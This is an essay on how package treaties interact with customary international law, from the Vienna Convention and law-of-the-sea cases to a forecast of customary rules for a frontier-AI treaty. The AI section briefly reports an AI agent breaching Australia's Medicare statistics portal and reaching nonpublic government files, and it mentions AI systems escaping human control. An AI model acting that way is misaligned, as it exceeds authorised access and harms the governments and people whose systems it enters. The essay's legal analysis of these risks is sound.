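Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. The principle is much older than the Convention. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled on a dispute over old Swiss rights to customs-free zones in France. It held that the Treaty of Versailles article on the zones did not bind Switzerland, which was not a party, except as far as Switzerland had accepted it, according to Lee (1983), in *The Law of the Sea Convention and Third States*.

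Under Article 35, an outsider takes on an obligation only if the parties intended to create it and the outsider accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, if the parties intended to give outsiders a right, the outsiders are presumed to assent unless they indicate otherwise. The Constantinople Convention of 1888, for instance, opened the Suez Canal to ships of every flag. Parties can attach conditions to such a right. For example, a country outside the United Nations may bring a dispute to the Security Council only if it first accepts the UN Charter's duties on peaceful settlement for that dispute.

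Articles 34 to 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties protect a package treaty well, because its parties can state that they intend its benefits only for members. But under Article 38, those articles do not prevent a treaty rule from becoming binding on an outside state as customary law. An outside state that relies on custom does not need the parties' permission, because it claims nothing under the treaty.

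The difference can matter a great deal, as in the 1978 drug case *United States v. Cadena*. The US Coast Guard boarded a Canadian-registered ship about 200 miles offshore and arrested Colombians for conspiring to import marijuana. A US appeals court held that Canada and Colombia could not rely on the 1958 Convention on the High Seas because neither was a party. Lee criticises the decision on the ground that the convention aimed to write down existing custom, which applied to every state whether or not it had ratified.

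### The North Sea tests

*North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969) is the leading judgment on how a treaty rule becomes custom. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands asked the International Court of Justice which rules applied to dividing the seabed between them. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance lines, on which every point is equally far from the two coasts. West Germany's coast bends inward, so these lines would have converged and left it with a small share. Article 6 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf prescribed equidistance where neighbours had no agreement and no special circumstances justified another line. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it. Its neighbours argued that the article bound it anyway, as custom.

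The Court disagreed by 11 votes to 6. It accepted that a treaty can generate custom but would not reach that result lightly, and it set three tests:

- **Norm-creating character**: the provision must be capable of serving as a general rule of law.
- **Widespread practice**: states must follow the rule extensively and almost uniformly, including the specially affected states, those whose interests the rule touches most. Very wide and representative membership of the treaty might be enough if it includes them.
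- **Opinio juris**: states must act as they do because they believe that the law requires or permits it.

The equidistance rule was weak on all three. Article 6 required neighbours to seek agreement first and allowed exceptions of uncertain scope, so it did not look like a general rule. The number of ratifications was respectable but too small. The convention had been in force for less than five years, though the Court did not consider a short period a bar if practice was extensive and nearly uniform. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but more than half of the states involved were or soon became parties to the convention, so they were presumably just applying the treaty. Nothing showed that the others had felt legally obliged to use equidistance.

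### Why the freedom to make reservations mattered

The Court also treated the right to make reservations as evidence against equidistance being customary law. The 1958 convention allowed reservations to every article except the first three, which define the continental shelf and the coastal state's rights over it. The Court reasoned that general law must apply equally to all states, so no state can have a right to exclude itself at will. The negotiators had apparently regarded the first three articles as existing or emerging law for everyone, and Article 6, which contains the equidistance rule, as an ordinary treaty term. The right to make reservations might not by itself prevent equidistance from eventually becoming customary law, but it made it considerably harder to argue that the convention had given the rule that status.

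Judge Max Sørensen, who dissented, saw no necessary connection between the two questions. A government may exclude the treaty version of a rule for reasons such as avoiding the treaty's dispute procedure, and still be bound by custom. The International Law Commission later took a similar position in its guide on reservations. Under the guide, a state may make a reservation to a clause that reflects custom, but the reservation does not release it from the customary rule.

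If the Court's reasoning is right, a ban on reservations removes one obstacle to a treaty's rules becoming customary law. This is awkward for the drafters of a package treaty, because the ban that stops members from choosing among its rules could make it easier for non-members to do so.

However, the ban is weak evidence that a rule is already custom. The drafters of 1958 banned reservations to only some articles, which showed which ones they considered fundamental. Article 309 of the law of the sea convention covers all 320 articles, including those on the finances of the International Seabed Authority, which are clearly not general law. The conference also adopted the ban to keep its compromises together. This shows that states accepted each rule as part of a trade, but not that they thought the rule was already law.

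### When states break the rule

Governments often violate rules they call law. The International Court of Justice considered how such violations affect customary law in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua and the mining of its harbours. The United States had excluded most disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter's ban on force. They instead applied the customary ban, which they found existed alongside the Charter.

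For the Court, it was enough that states generally followed a rule and treated departures as breaches rather than as signs of a new rule. A government that sends troops abroad and claims self-defence even strengthens the ban on force, because by offering that excuse it acknowledges that the ban exists.

Another point in the same judgment matters more for packages. When a party breaks an essential clause of a treaty, the others may be able to suspend a different clause. But if both clauses are also customary law, one state's breach of the first does not justify another state in ignoring the second.

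Suppose a coastal state closes a strait to foreign warships. Under a treaty that exchanged passage for 200-mile resource zones, a naval power might suspend its duty to respect that state's zone. If both rules are custom, the customary duty remains. The naval power could still take countermeasures, which are temporary and proportionate steps to make the other state comply, but it could not treat the exchange as cancelled. Rules from a package can therefore survive as custom without the link that made each conditional on another.

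### When nearly everyone has joined

In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted sixteen conclusions on how to identify custom. They are not binding, but they are the most authoritative short guide to the subject. Anyone who asserts a customary rule must show both a general practice and its acceptance as law, with separate evidence for each. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular time. Under conclusion 11, a treaty rule can reflect custom in three ways:

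- The treaty wrote down a customary rule that already existed.
- A rule was emerging before the treaty, and the treaty led states to settle on it.
- The rule was new in the treaty, and states later followed it generally and accepted it as law.

According to the Commission's commentary, a state's compliance with a treaty is no evidence of custom if the state complies only because it is a party. More useful evidence comes from non-parties that follow the treaty's rule and from parties that apply it in their dealings with non-parties.

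In lectures published in 1970, Richard Baxter, an American scholar who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, called it a paradox that a treaty's success makes customary law on the same subject harder to prove. As more states join, fewer remain outside whose behaviour could show what the law is without the treaty. If 40 of the UN's 193 members join a treaty, an investigator can study the other 153. Only about 25 remain outside the law of the sea convention, and several of these have no coast.

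The paradox gives a package treaty some protection against outsiders, since a nearly universal treaty leaves them little independent practice to cite. How parties treat the remaining outsiders can also be evidence of custom, but only if the parties' reasons are known. A coastal state that lets an American warship through a strait may believe that custom requires it, or may prefer not to quarrel with the United States.

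### The dispute of 1982 and 1983

These questions arose in diplomacy as soon as President Reagan refused to sign the law of the sea convention in July 1982. At the closing session in December, the conference's president, Tommy Koh, reported that many delegations thought a state could not "pick what it likes" and disregard the rest, as Harlow (1985) quotes him in *Correspondence*. Koh's own opinion, which Lee reproduces, was that it was "factually incorrect and legally insupportable" to regard everything except the seabed part as custom.

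Koh's best example was the continental shelf. Article 76 extended the shelf beyond earlier definitions, and this extension favoured countries with broad underwater margins. In return, these countries agreed to share revenue from the shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. Koh concluded that a state outside the convention could not invoke Article 76. He said transit passage through straits was also new.

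Other delegations supported him. Lee found that seven spoke against rights for outsiders in the closing debates and none spoke in favour. The seven included industrialised states such as Canada and the Soviet Union as well as developing countries such as Indonesia and Tanzania. Iran, which borders the Strait of Hormuz, declared on signing that only parties could claim transit passage. These statements also weaken any claim under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention. Although the law of the sea convention grants transit passage to "all ships and aircraft", governments that openly opposed rights for outsiders can hardly have intended to grant them.

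The United States relied on custom instead. James Malone, who led its delegation, argued in October 1982 that the convention's navigation rules contained existing customary law and so applied to everyone. Another State Department official, Theodore Kronmiller, told the Senate that other countries could not limit American rights to navigate or mine the seabed without American consent. Elliot Richardson, who had led the delegation from 1977 to 1980, disagreed with both, telling the press that "we can't pick and choose".

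In March 1983 Reagan offered to recognise coastal states' rights in the waters off their shores, as the convention described them, if those states recognised American rights and freedoms there. The offer kept the convention's exchange of navigation rights for coastal resource rights, both of which benefited the United States, and left out the seabed regime.

### Does a package limit what can become custom?

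Caminos and Molitor made the most developed legal case against the American position in *Progressive Development of International Law and the Package Deal* (1985). They accepted that outsiders keep any right they have under custom independently of the convention, but argued that the convention was "an indivisible package of interrelated compromises", so outsiders could not generally use it to prove that a new right was custom.

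They drew on how states had negotiated the text. American officials had themselves called it a package, and Malone had told a Senate committee in 1981 that a successful treaty had to be one. Caminos and Molitor also cite statements by sixteen other delegations, including Colombia's. The text forbade reservations. The usual ways of telling whether governments regarded an article as law also did not work. Baxter had suggested looking at how each state voted on it, but the conference worked by consensus and took no votes on most articles. A government that agreed to transit passage might have considered it a legal right, or might only have wanted a 200-mile zone in return.

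On this view, transit passage was a new right that a state outside the convention could not claim. The older right of innocent passage through territorial waters was undoubtedly custom in its basic form, but the convention's detailed changes to it might not be.

Bruce Harlow, a retired rear admiral who had been vice-chairman of the US delegation, replied that negotiators trade unrelated subjects against each other all the time, but that when a treaty is carried out, it makes sense to keep together only the rules that depend on each other in practice. For example, a state made up of islands that claims the waters between them should have to let ships through, because the two rules balance each other. Passage through a strait has no such connection to mining in the middle of the Pacific. Harlow also thought it unworkable to have one set of navigation rules for parties and another for everyone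 else.

He denied that transit passage was new. Naval powers had used straits in much this way for decades, he wrote, and the convention had only put the right into words. Submarines are a problem for this argument, because other states can accept a practice only if they know about it. Lee reports Harlow's answer that if a submarine calls at one port and later at another, anyone can work out that it passed through the strait between them.

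Gamble and Frankowska (1984), in *The 1982 Convention and Customary Law of the Sea*, rejected any single answer for the whole convention. They sorted its rules into those that repeated old custom, those that recorded custom formed since 1958 and those that might become custom later. The articles that set up the Seabed Authority fitted none of these groups. Only parties take part in the Authority, on the convention's terms, so those articles would remain treaty law.

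Harlow conceded that package negotiation makes it difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell how much support an individual article has on its merits. This was a serious problem for the American position in 1985, because only 20 states had ratified the convention and its newest rules had been practised only briefly. But it is a problem of evidence, which later practice can solve. A coastguard officer who stops a foreign trawler inside a 200-mile zone decades after the conference is unlikely to be thinking about what his government conceded on the seabed. Caminos and Molitor showed why signing a package proves little about custom, but they did not show that its rules can never become custom.

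In June 1985, in a case between Libya and Malta, the International Court of Justice confirmed that state practice had made the 200-mile economic zone part of customary law. The convention did not enter into force until nine years later.

### A package before the Court: Nicaragua v. Colombia

A later case tested both sides of the argument. In 2013 Nicaragua, which is a party to the convention, asked the International Court of Justice to draw a boundary where its continental shelf claim overlapped with that of Colombia, which is not a party. Every coastal state has a continental shelf out to 200 nautical miles, whatever the shape of the seabed, but its shelf extends further only where the seabed continues its land territory. Nicaragua claimed such an extended shelf in the Caribbean, and part of it lay within 200 nautical miles of Colombia's coast.

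The Court first had to decide whether there could be any overlap. Its judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Question of the Delimitation of the Continental Shelf between Nicaragua and Colombia* (2023), proceeds as follows:

1. Custom governs the case because Colombia is not a party to the convention.
2. The convention is a "package deal" of interdependent texts. Even so, its definition of the continental shelf and several of its main articles on the economic zone are custom.
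3. The rules on the shelf and on the economic zone belong together within 200 miles, because the convention makes rights to the seabed in the zone subject to its part on the shelf.
4. States that exploit an extended shelf must make payments through the Seabed Authority. This would serve no purpose if the shelf came out of a neighbour's 200 miles, so the negotiators must have assumed that extended shelves would reach only into the international seabed.
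5. The great majority of states that have submitted extended claims to the UN's Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf stopped at their neighbours' 200-mile lines. This practice is wide and long enough to count as evidence of opinio juris, even if some states had other motives too.

The Court concluded that under custom a state's extended shelf may not reach within 200 miles of another state's coast. Nicaragua's claim therefore failed, and the Court did not need to draw a boundary. The judges rejected Nicaragua's first two requests, on the mainland and the main islands, by 13 votes to 4. They rejected the third, on two smaller features, by 12 to 5, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 13 July 2023* (2023).

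Koh's prediction about Article 76 proved wrong. The Court applied the convention's definition of the shelf in favour of a state that had never joined the convention and against one that had. It did not discuss Caminos and Molitor's argument, and both parties had based their cases on custom. But it described the convention as a package and still applied parts of it as custom.

The judgment is also hard to reconcile with Baxter's paradox. The International Court of Justice said that the very large number of parties had contributed significantly to forming certain customary rules. On that view, the more states join a package, the more available its rules become to outsiders.

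The package still influenced the result, because the Court used the connections between the convention's articles to decide what custom was. It had reasoned similarly in a 2012 case between the same countries. The convention gives islands the same maritime zones as other land but denies an economic zone and a shelf to rocks that cannot sustain human life or an economy. The Court called these rules an "indivisible régime" and held that all of them were custom. A state outside the convention therefore could not claim the zones for its islands and ignore the limit for rocks. The Commission's 2018 commentary accepts this kind of reasoning as an aid, to be used with caution.

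This is close to Harlow's distinction. Limits that define a right can become custom along with it, but concessions on unrelated subjects do not automatically do so.

### Did the Court invent the rule?

Judge Peter Tomka thought the Court had "invented" the rule. In the *Dissenting opinion of Judge Tomka* (2023), he pointed out that the convention nowhere says an extended shelf must stop at a neighbour's 200-mile line. The conference never debated the question, as the majority acknowledged, so he found no basis for the assumption attributed to the negotiators. He also asked why the Court had not applied the rule in 2012, when Colombia made the same argument.

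His objections to the evidence concern both elements of custom. The majority had covered practice in a single paragraph. By his count, up to 20 states had accepted, in their claims, court pleadings or elsewhere, that an extended shelf could enter a neighbour's 200 miles. States that kept their claims outside a neighbour's 200 miles might have done so for practical reasons, because a neighbour's objection can block the Commission's review, as had happened to Nicaragua's own submission for a decade. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, had argued in a case against Barbados that such overlap was lawful. In 2009, unable to get a promise from Barbados not to object, it submitted a claim that avoided the disputed waters but maintained its view of the law.

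Alexianu (2023), in *The Nicaragua v. Colombia Continental Shelf Judgment*, partly defends the Court. Colombia had identified 51 of 55 submissions that stayed outside neighbours' 200-mile zones, and Tomka himself accepted, following the 1986 judgment, that practice need not be perfectly consistent. Alexianu suggests that the Court combined two methods, deriving a likely rule from the convention's structure in nine paragraphs and then checking it against practice in one. Kong and Chen (2025), in *A critical Analysis of the ICJ's Identification of Customary International Law*, are harsher, concluding that the Court failed to apply the two-element test and in effect rewrote the convention, which is a task for legislators.

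The criticism is stronger on opinio juris than on practice. If a state had a good practical reason to hold back, its restraint is weak evidence of what it thought the law was, however many states did the same. The 2023 judgment also contrasts sharply with the 1969 one, in which the Court refused to infer custom from boundaries drawn by parties to a treaty. In 2023 it relied mainly on claims that parties had made under one. One difference is that Article 6 expressly required equidistance in some cases, whereas the convention contains no express rule on the overlap.

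Tomka, in dissent, would have let a non-party rely on more of the convention than the majority did. He had no doubt that the key provisions on the shelf's outer limits were custom, including detailed formulas on which the majority did not rule. His dissent therefore does not support the view that a package's rules are reserved for its members.

### What an outsider can and cannot get

Only some parts of the law of the sea package have become customary law. The table shows the position of a coastal state that has not joined the convention.

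| Part of the package | Can an outsider claim it, or does it owe it, as custom? |
|---|---|
| 200-mile economic zone | Yes, together with the main duties towards other states in the zone |
| Continental shelf | Yes, but not inside another state's 200 miles if the shelf is an extended one |
| Detailed formulas for the outer edge of the shelf | Not settled; the Court left the question open in 2023 |
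| Transit passage through straits | Disputed; the United States claims it, and Iran reserved it for parties |
| Duty to share revenue from the extended shelf | No court has held that outsiders owe it |
| Seat in the Seabed Authority, mining contracts and compulsory dispute settlement | No; these depend on membership |

An outsider can gain most clearly at the members' expense on the extended continental shelf. In December 2023 the United States published limits for its shelf beyond 200 miles, an area of about one million square kilometres, treating the convention's formulas as customary law. Parties that exploit such areas must generally pay a share of production, rising to 7 per cent, but the United States has no treaty duty to do so. Koh had said the package ruled out this result, and Russia objected to the American claim for much the same reason.

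Custom can also work against outsiders, because a state that leaves a treaty remains bound by any of the treaty's rules that have become custom. Caminos and Molitor thought that even the principle behind the seabed regime could become custom separately from the treaty. Under that principle, states may mine the international seabed only under international rules. To avoid being bound, the United States would then need to show that it was a persistent objector, a state that openly and consistently opposed the rule while it was forming. Its present plans to license mining on its own depend partly on this unsettled question.

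Drafters can limit what outsiders can claim in a few ways. They can declare that the treaty's benefits are for parties only, which defeats a claim to treaty rights under Article 36. They can record that a rule is new and that states accepted it in exchange for others, so that nobody can cite the text itself as proof of existing custom. They can also tie a right to its limits so closely that a court would treat them as one rule, as one did with islands and rocks. But they cannot forbid custom from forming later, because it depends on what states then do and believe.

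An indivisible package can still exclude outsiders from benefits that someone has to deliver. Ships can cross straits without help from the treaty's members, but a mining contract requires an authority to sign it, and a binding judgment requires a court with jurisdiction. Customary law may give an outside state the same general rights as the members, but it does not admit that state to their institutions or entitle it to their money or goods.

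## What customary law could form on frontier AI if states accept different parts?

A state outside a package treaty may be able to claim some of the treaty's benefits under customary law, but it could also become bound by some of the treaty's duties. If states accept different parts of an AI bargain, their practice would support some rules and undermine others. No such practice exists yet, so all the forecasts below apply the tests for custom to hypothetical cases.

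### Which safety duties are general enough?

A treaty provision can become custom only if it could serve as a general rule of law. A duty to warn other states of a serious danger easily meets this test. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, as Kenny (2023) recounts, the International Court of Justice held that Albania, which knew about the mines, should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching ships. The Court set no deadline and named no office to receive the warning, because the duty made sense without them. A duty to tell a foreign government that an AI agent has entered its hospital network could be just as simple. A five-day deadline or an agreed list of near misses would still need a treaty.

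A right of entry for evaluators is much less suitable as a customary rule. Somebody has to accredit the evaluators, decide which models and records they may see, and protect the developer's secrets, and custom cannot create a body to do this. Custom might support a more basic duty to assess risks, though. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to study a project's environmental impact as one form of states' more general duty to assess environmental risks, but it left the content of each assessment largely to the state concerned. By analogy, custom might one day require governments to make sure that someone tests dangerous models, without giving foreigners a right to test them.

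Deployment limits face a different problem because a limit on training compute becomes outdated and needs an institution to update it. Custom can contain numbers that stay meaningful for decades, such as the 200-mile limit of the economic zone. On deployment, custom could at most require a government not to let a company release a model that the government knows will probably cause serious harm abroad.

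### The existing duty to prevent harm abroad

Customary law already requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. An early source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which the United States complained about fumes from a Canadian smelter. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that takes every reasonable step has complied even if the harm occurs. Passing a law without ever enforcing it does not meet the duty.

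What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. The International Court of Justice listed several factors in 2025:

- **The risk.** The more likely and the more serious the harm, the more care a state must take.
- **The science.** States must look for the information they need, and uncertainty does not excuse them from acting on plausible signs of danger.
- **The state's capabilities.** Countries with more money and technical skill have to do more.
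- **Current standards.** These can come from non-binding texts as well as treaties.
- **Procedure.** States must assess risks and sometimes notify and consult other states.

If the duty covered AI, the United States and China would have to take the most care, since they have the most capable developers and the most expertise. The factor on standards could also give a deployment limit some indirect effect. If most governments with frontier developers required a certain test before release, a government that required no test would find it harder to argue that it had been diligent, even though no customary rule prescribed that test.

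### Does the duty cover AI?

*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) argues that two customary principles apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Under the principle from *Corfu Channel*, a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Knowledge includes what a government should have known, and Coco and Dias think governments should know that AI systems can fail in situations they weren't trained for. Under the no-harm principle, a state must prevent and redress significant cross-border harm, even if the activity causing it is lawful. A known risk triggers this duty, even if it is only a small chance of disaster.

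The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 shows how the two principles differ. The no-harm principle probably wouldn't apply, because it requires significant harm, meaning a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property. The Australian review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. The *Corfu Channel* principle might apply if entering a government's nonpublic files violates that government's rights. Australia would then have to show that the United States should have foreseen the breach. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* notes that reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed, so foreseeability would be easier to show if another breach occurred.

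Whether the duty to prevent transboundary harm covers non-physical harm is also disputed. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles on the duty to physical effects. Coco and Dias respond that states have also treated lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people as harm. Costa Rica officially holds that the duty extends to non-physical harm through digital technology, such as disinformation campaigns. Its statement is good evidence of Costa Rica's view of the law, but a general rule would need many more such statements from other states.

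Human rights law offers another route. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states' duty to protect life covers threats from AI, even from a system that has escaped human control, because the duty does not depend on a human causing the threat. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster. The paper also argues that a state must address threats from its territory to people in other countries. This route has less force for the two leading AI states, the United States and China. Neither is subject to the European Court, China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States has long denied that this treaty applies outside its territory.

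### The case against stretching it

Kenny rejects the idea that due diligence is a general duty from which lawyers can derive obligations in any field. In his view, it only describes how carefully a state must comply with some other rule, which lawyers must identify first. In *Corfu Channel*, he identifies that rule as ships' right of innocent passage through territorial waters. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice warned that a duty to prevent one kind of act does not establish a general standard for all others.

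His best evidence is that states declined to recognise such a duty in cybersecurity when they had the chance. In 2021 a UN group of experts from 25 governments, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but called this a "voluntary, non-binding norm". In a parallel UN process open to all states, participants could not agree to include the idea in the main report, even as a non-binding norm. Kenny knows of no case in which a government defended against cyberattacks from its territory because it believed due diligence legally required it to.

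Government positions differ. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands, which have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. Coco and Dias also trace the no-harm principle to disputes about weapons and the treatment of foreigners that long predate environmental law.

Kenny's objection is strong for AI agents that break into computer networks, because states agreed only on a voluntary norm in that field. It is weaker if an AI system causes a chemical leak that crosses a border, because the existing duty covers that harm, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or a program opened the valve. Due diligence is therefore likely to apply to physical disasters first, even though most of the known incidents of 2026 were digital.

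Even where the duty applies, it may take effect too late to prevent a release. According to Coco and Dias, a state breaches the no-harm principle only after harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. Failing to assess a risk can be a separate breach under environmental law, but no court has applied that rule to AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the Partnership on AI, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents on their territory. It acknowledges that responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, but agents may behave unpredictably.

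### What the climate opinion says about outsiders

The July 2025 opinion is the nearest model for an AI treaty that some important states refuse to join. Advisory opinions do not bind states, though governments and courts give them considerable weight. The International Court of Justice reasoned as follows:

1. Treaty duties and customary duties exist separately, but each helps to interpret the other.
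2. If a state complies with the climate treaties fully and in good faith, this suggests that it substantially complies with its customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate. It does not prove that the state has met them.
3. A state outside the treaties owes the same customary duties. If it cooperates with the parties in a way equivalent to a party, it may in certain instances count as fulfilling them.
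4. If it does not cooperate in this way, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices satisfy custom.

In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster gives the example of the United States, which remains bound by customary climate duties after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer agrees that the duties apply to every state but finds the content of the duty to prevent harm unclear. This uncertainty could considerably weaken the burden of proof, because a government can more easily claim to have met a vague standard.

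Applied to AI, this reasoning would give treaty members a modest legal advantage. A government that reported incidents, admitted evaluators and enforced deployment limits could point to its record if one of its companies' models harmed another country. A non-member would have to defend its own oversight system from scratch, but it could do so without admitting the treaty's evaluators, for example by showing that its national institute tested models rigorously and could stop a release.

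But a court would first have to find that a customary duty covered the harm in question, which was easier for the climate judges. They considered the climate part of the environment, so they could apply environmental law without extending a duty to a new field. They also described the risk as "indisputably established", relying on reports by the UN's climate panel, and could draw on three treaties and more than thirty years of practice. Scientists disagree more about the risks of frontier AI, and no comparable treaties exist.

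The International Court of Justice also found a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. States need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to find ways to act collectively. If a similar duty developed for AI, a government could still negotiate a package treaty and then reject it, but it would find it harder to justify refusing to discuss common risks at all.

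### If the United States and China stay out

If sixty states joined a treaty with all three safety duties but the United States and China did not, the members would send each other incident reports, admit evaluators and delay releases. Even if extensive, this practice would be weak evidence of custom because the members would be carrying out their treaty. Most of them would also have no frontier developer, so admitting evaluators would be almost no burden.

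The practice of specially affected states would carry the most weight. The United States and China are clearly specially affected by rules about building and releasing frontier models. The International Law Commission has cautioned that the term does not simply mean powerful states, so countries that suffer AI incidents could be specially affected by a rule about warnings. Australia's practice would then carry more weight despite its small AI industry.

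A customary duty to warn could probably emerge in this case, but only through dealings with states outside the treaty. If members warned the United States and China as well as each other, and said the law required it, they would be doing more than their treaty required. If either then sent warnings in return, or protested when it received none, that would be fairly strong evidence of a customary duty. A rule on evaluation access could hardly form while the two states with the most important developers kept foreign evaluators out. A fixed deployment limit would fail to become custom for the same reason, though the members' tests might influence what due diligence required.

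### If the two powers agree only on incident notices

In the second case, the United States and China set up their planned incident channel and accept nothing else. Suppose each sends the other a dozen notices over five years. These notices would be practice by the two states whose conduct matters most for frontier AI.

Use of the channel might still create no general rule. If both governments described it as a voluntary way to avoid misunderstandings, opinio juris would be missing. If they described it as an obligation, it might bind only the two of them. In a 1960 case between Portugal and India, the International Court of Justice accepted that two states can develop a custom that binds only them.

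A general duty to warn would depend on how the United States and China treated other states. Suppose an American AI agent damaged systems in China and Kenya, and the United States warned only China. That would suggest it considered warnings part of a bilateral arrangement. If it warned both countries, and other governments began to do the same, a customary duty to warn could form without a broader treaty. This practice would not support a rule on evaluators or deployment limits, and the two powers' silence on those subjects would count against one.

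### If everyone joins but some exclude evaluators

In the third case, nearly every state joins, including both leading powers, but the treaty permits reservations to evaluation access and twenty states make them. Incident reporting and deployment limits would then have very wide and representative support, which might be enough to form customary law under the *North Sea* tests. The best further evidence would be how members treated the few outsiders and what any state did after withdrawing.

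Evaluation access would probably remain only a treaty duty, because allowing reservations to it would count against its becoming custom, as it did for the equidistance rule in 1969. The twenty states' refusal would carry little weight if none of them had frontier developers, but if they included the United States or China, state practice would be divided where it matters most.

The refusing states would presumably still test models through their own institutes. Over time, that testing could support the more basic customary duty to assess risks, with each state choosing its method. Under the climate opinion's reasoning, a refusing state might also lose part of the legal advantage of membership, because it could not point to full compliance with all three duties and might have to show that its own testing was equivalent.

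The table summarises these forecasts.

| What states accept | Duty to warn | Foreign evaluators' right of entry | Deployment limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty states accept everything; the United States and China stay out | Possible, if members and outsiders warn each other as a matter of law | Very unlikely | No fixed limit; members' tests may inform due diligence |
| The United States and China accept incident notices only | Possible between the two; general only if they also warn others | No basis | No basis |
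| Nearly all join; twenty exclude evaluators | Likely | Unlikely, though a duty to assess risks could form | A general duty to test before release is possible; a numerical limit is unlikely |

### Could the United States exempt itself by objecting?

To escape a new customary rule as a persistent objector, a state must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. The objection also has to concern an identifiable rule.

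The American statements of 2026 are clear and public, but they address AI regulation more broadly. According to Veja, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI and any measure meant to control and stifle it. He also said in the speech that the technology had some negative aspects that required great care.

These remarks would be useful evidence against a duty to admit evaluators from an international agency or to obey a global deployment limit, because an American lawyer could later cite them to show that the government had opposed such rules from the start. They don't concern a duty to warn, and the government's agreement with China in September to create a channel for incidents tends to support one. Trump's reluctance to work more closely with China on AI is a policy rather than a legal position.

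To become a persistent objector, the United States would have to say that it does not accept a particular rule as law, and keep saying so through changes of government. It would also have to act consistently. If it accused China of violating international law by concealing an AI incident, it could hardly deny that it had a duty to warn of such incidents itself.

States can no longer object to the duty to prevent environmental harm, which is already established and which the United States invoked against Canada. The United States could still argue that the duty does not extend to AI, but that would be a dispute about the rule's scope. China has not objected to international rules in this way, and declining to sign the Call for Control is not a rejection of a customary rule.

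Persistent objection may matter less than it seems, because it helps a state only if the rule forms despite that state's opposition. If both leading powers resisted a right of entry for evaluators, the rule would probably never form, and neither would need an exemption.

### Why pledges and declarations count for little

OpenAI is a company, not a state, so its email telling Australia about the Medicare breach was not American state practice. Voluntary promises to host evaluators do not count toward customary law either, since no government has said that the law requires them. If governments began to require evaluation by law and treated this as an international obligation, their laws would be relevant evidence of a customary rule.

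Governments signed the Call for Control, which is an advantage. But the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland only "calls for" its safety measures and asks UN members to "explore" a new institution. Governments usually use this kind of wording for rules they would like to have. The statement also says that states and companies must develop and use AI in line with international law, but does not explain what that law requires.

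Non-binding texts can sometimes be evidence of opinio juris. The International Court of Justice has used a 1970 General Assembly resolution as such evidence, and said in 2025 that decisions by the parties to the climate treaties may also help to identify custom. Whether a text counts depends on whether states were expressing a legal view. A General Assembly resolution declaring that every state has a legal duty to warn others of serious AI incidents would be much better evidence than the Call for Control, especially if the United States and China voted for it.

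Reporting practice is also too uneven at present for custom to form. According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, approaches to reporting and escalating incidents vary widely between jurisdictions. The EU and California require developers to report to their own authorities, which is not the same as warning a foreign government.

### If only the easy duties become law

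In all three patterns, the duty to warn has the best chance of becoming custom, and the duties that constrain developers most have the worst. Supporters of a package have reason to worry about this, because a government could send occasional warnings, let its own institute test models and claim to meet every obligation that international law imposes. It could then treat evaluation access as optional and expect something from others in return for it. Once every state owes a duty, a state can also no longer offer it as a concession in return for chips.

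The main argument for partial custom is that a customary duty to warn would bind even states that never join a treaty. The duty would also continue if a treaty collapsed or another state broke a different duty. Warnings could also strengthen the harder duties. Each reported incident adds to what governments know about how AI systems fail, and due diligence becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. After several similar warnings, a government could no longer plausibly say that it had not foreseen the next incident.

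This second view is more convincing for warnings. A government seems unlikely to reject a whole package because it already had to report serious incidents, and the information would help everyone in the meantime. The danger is greater with evaluation, because if states came to accept testing by a national institute as all the law requires, a later proposal for foreign evaluators would have to overcome a settled practice.

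Treaty drafters could reduce this danger by describing the two duties differently. They could state that the duty to warn reflects existing law, which would help anyone trying to hold states outside the treaty to it. They could also state that national testing is a minimum for evaluation and does not replace the access that members owe each other. Neither statement would settle what custom requires, but courts and governments could cite both as evidence of what the parties believed.
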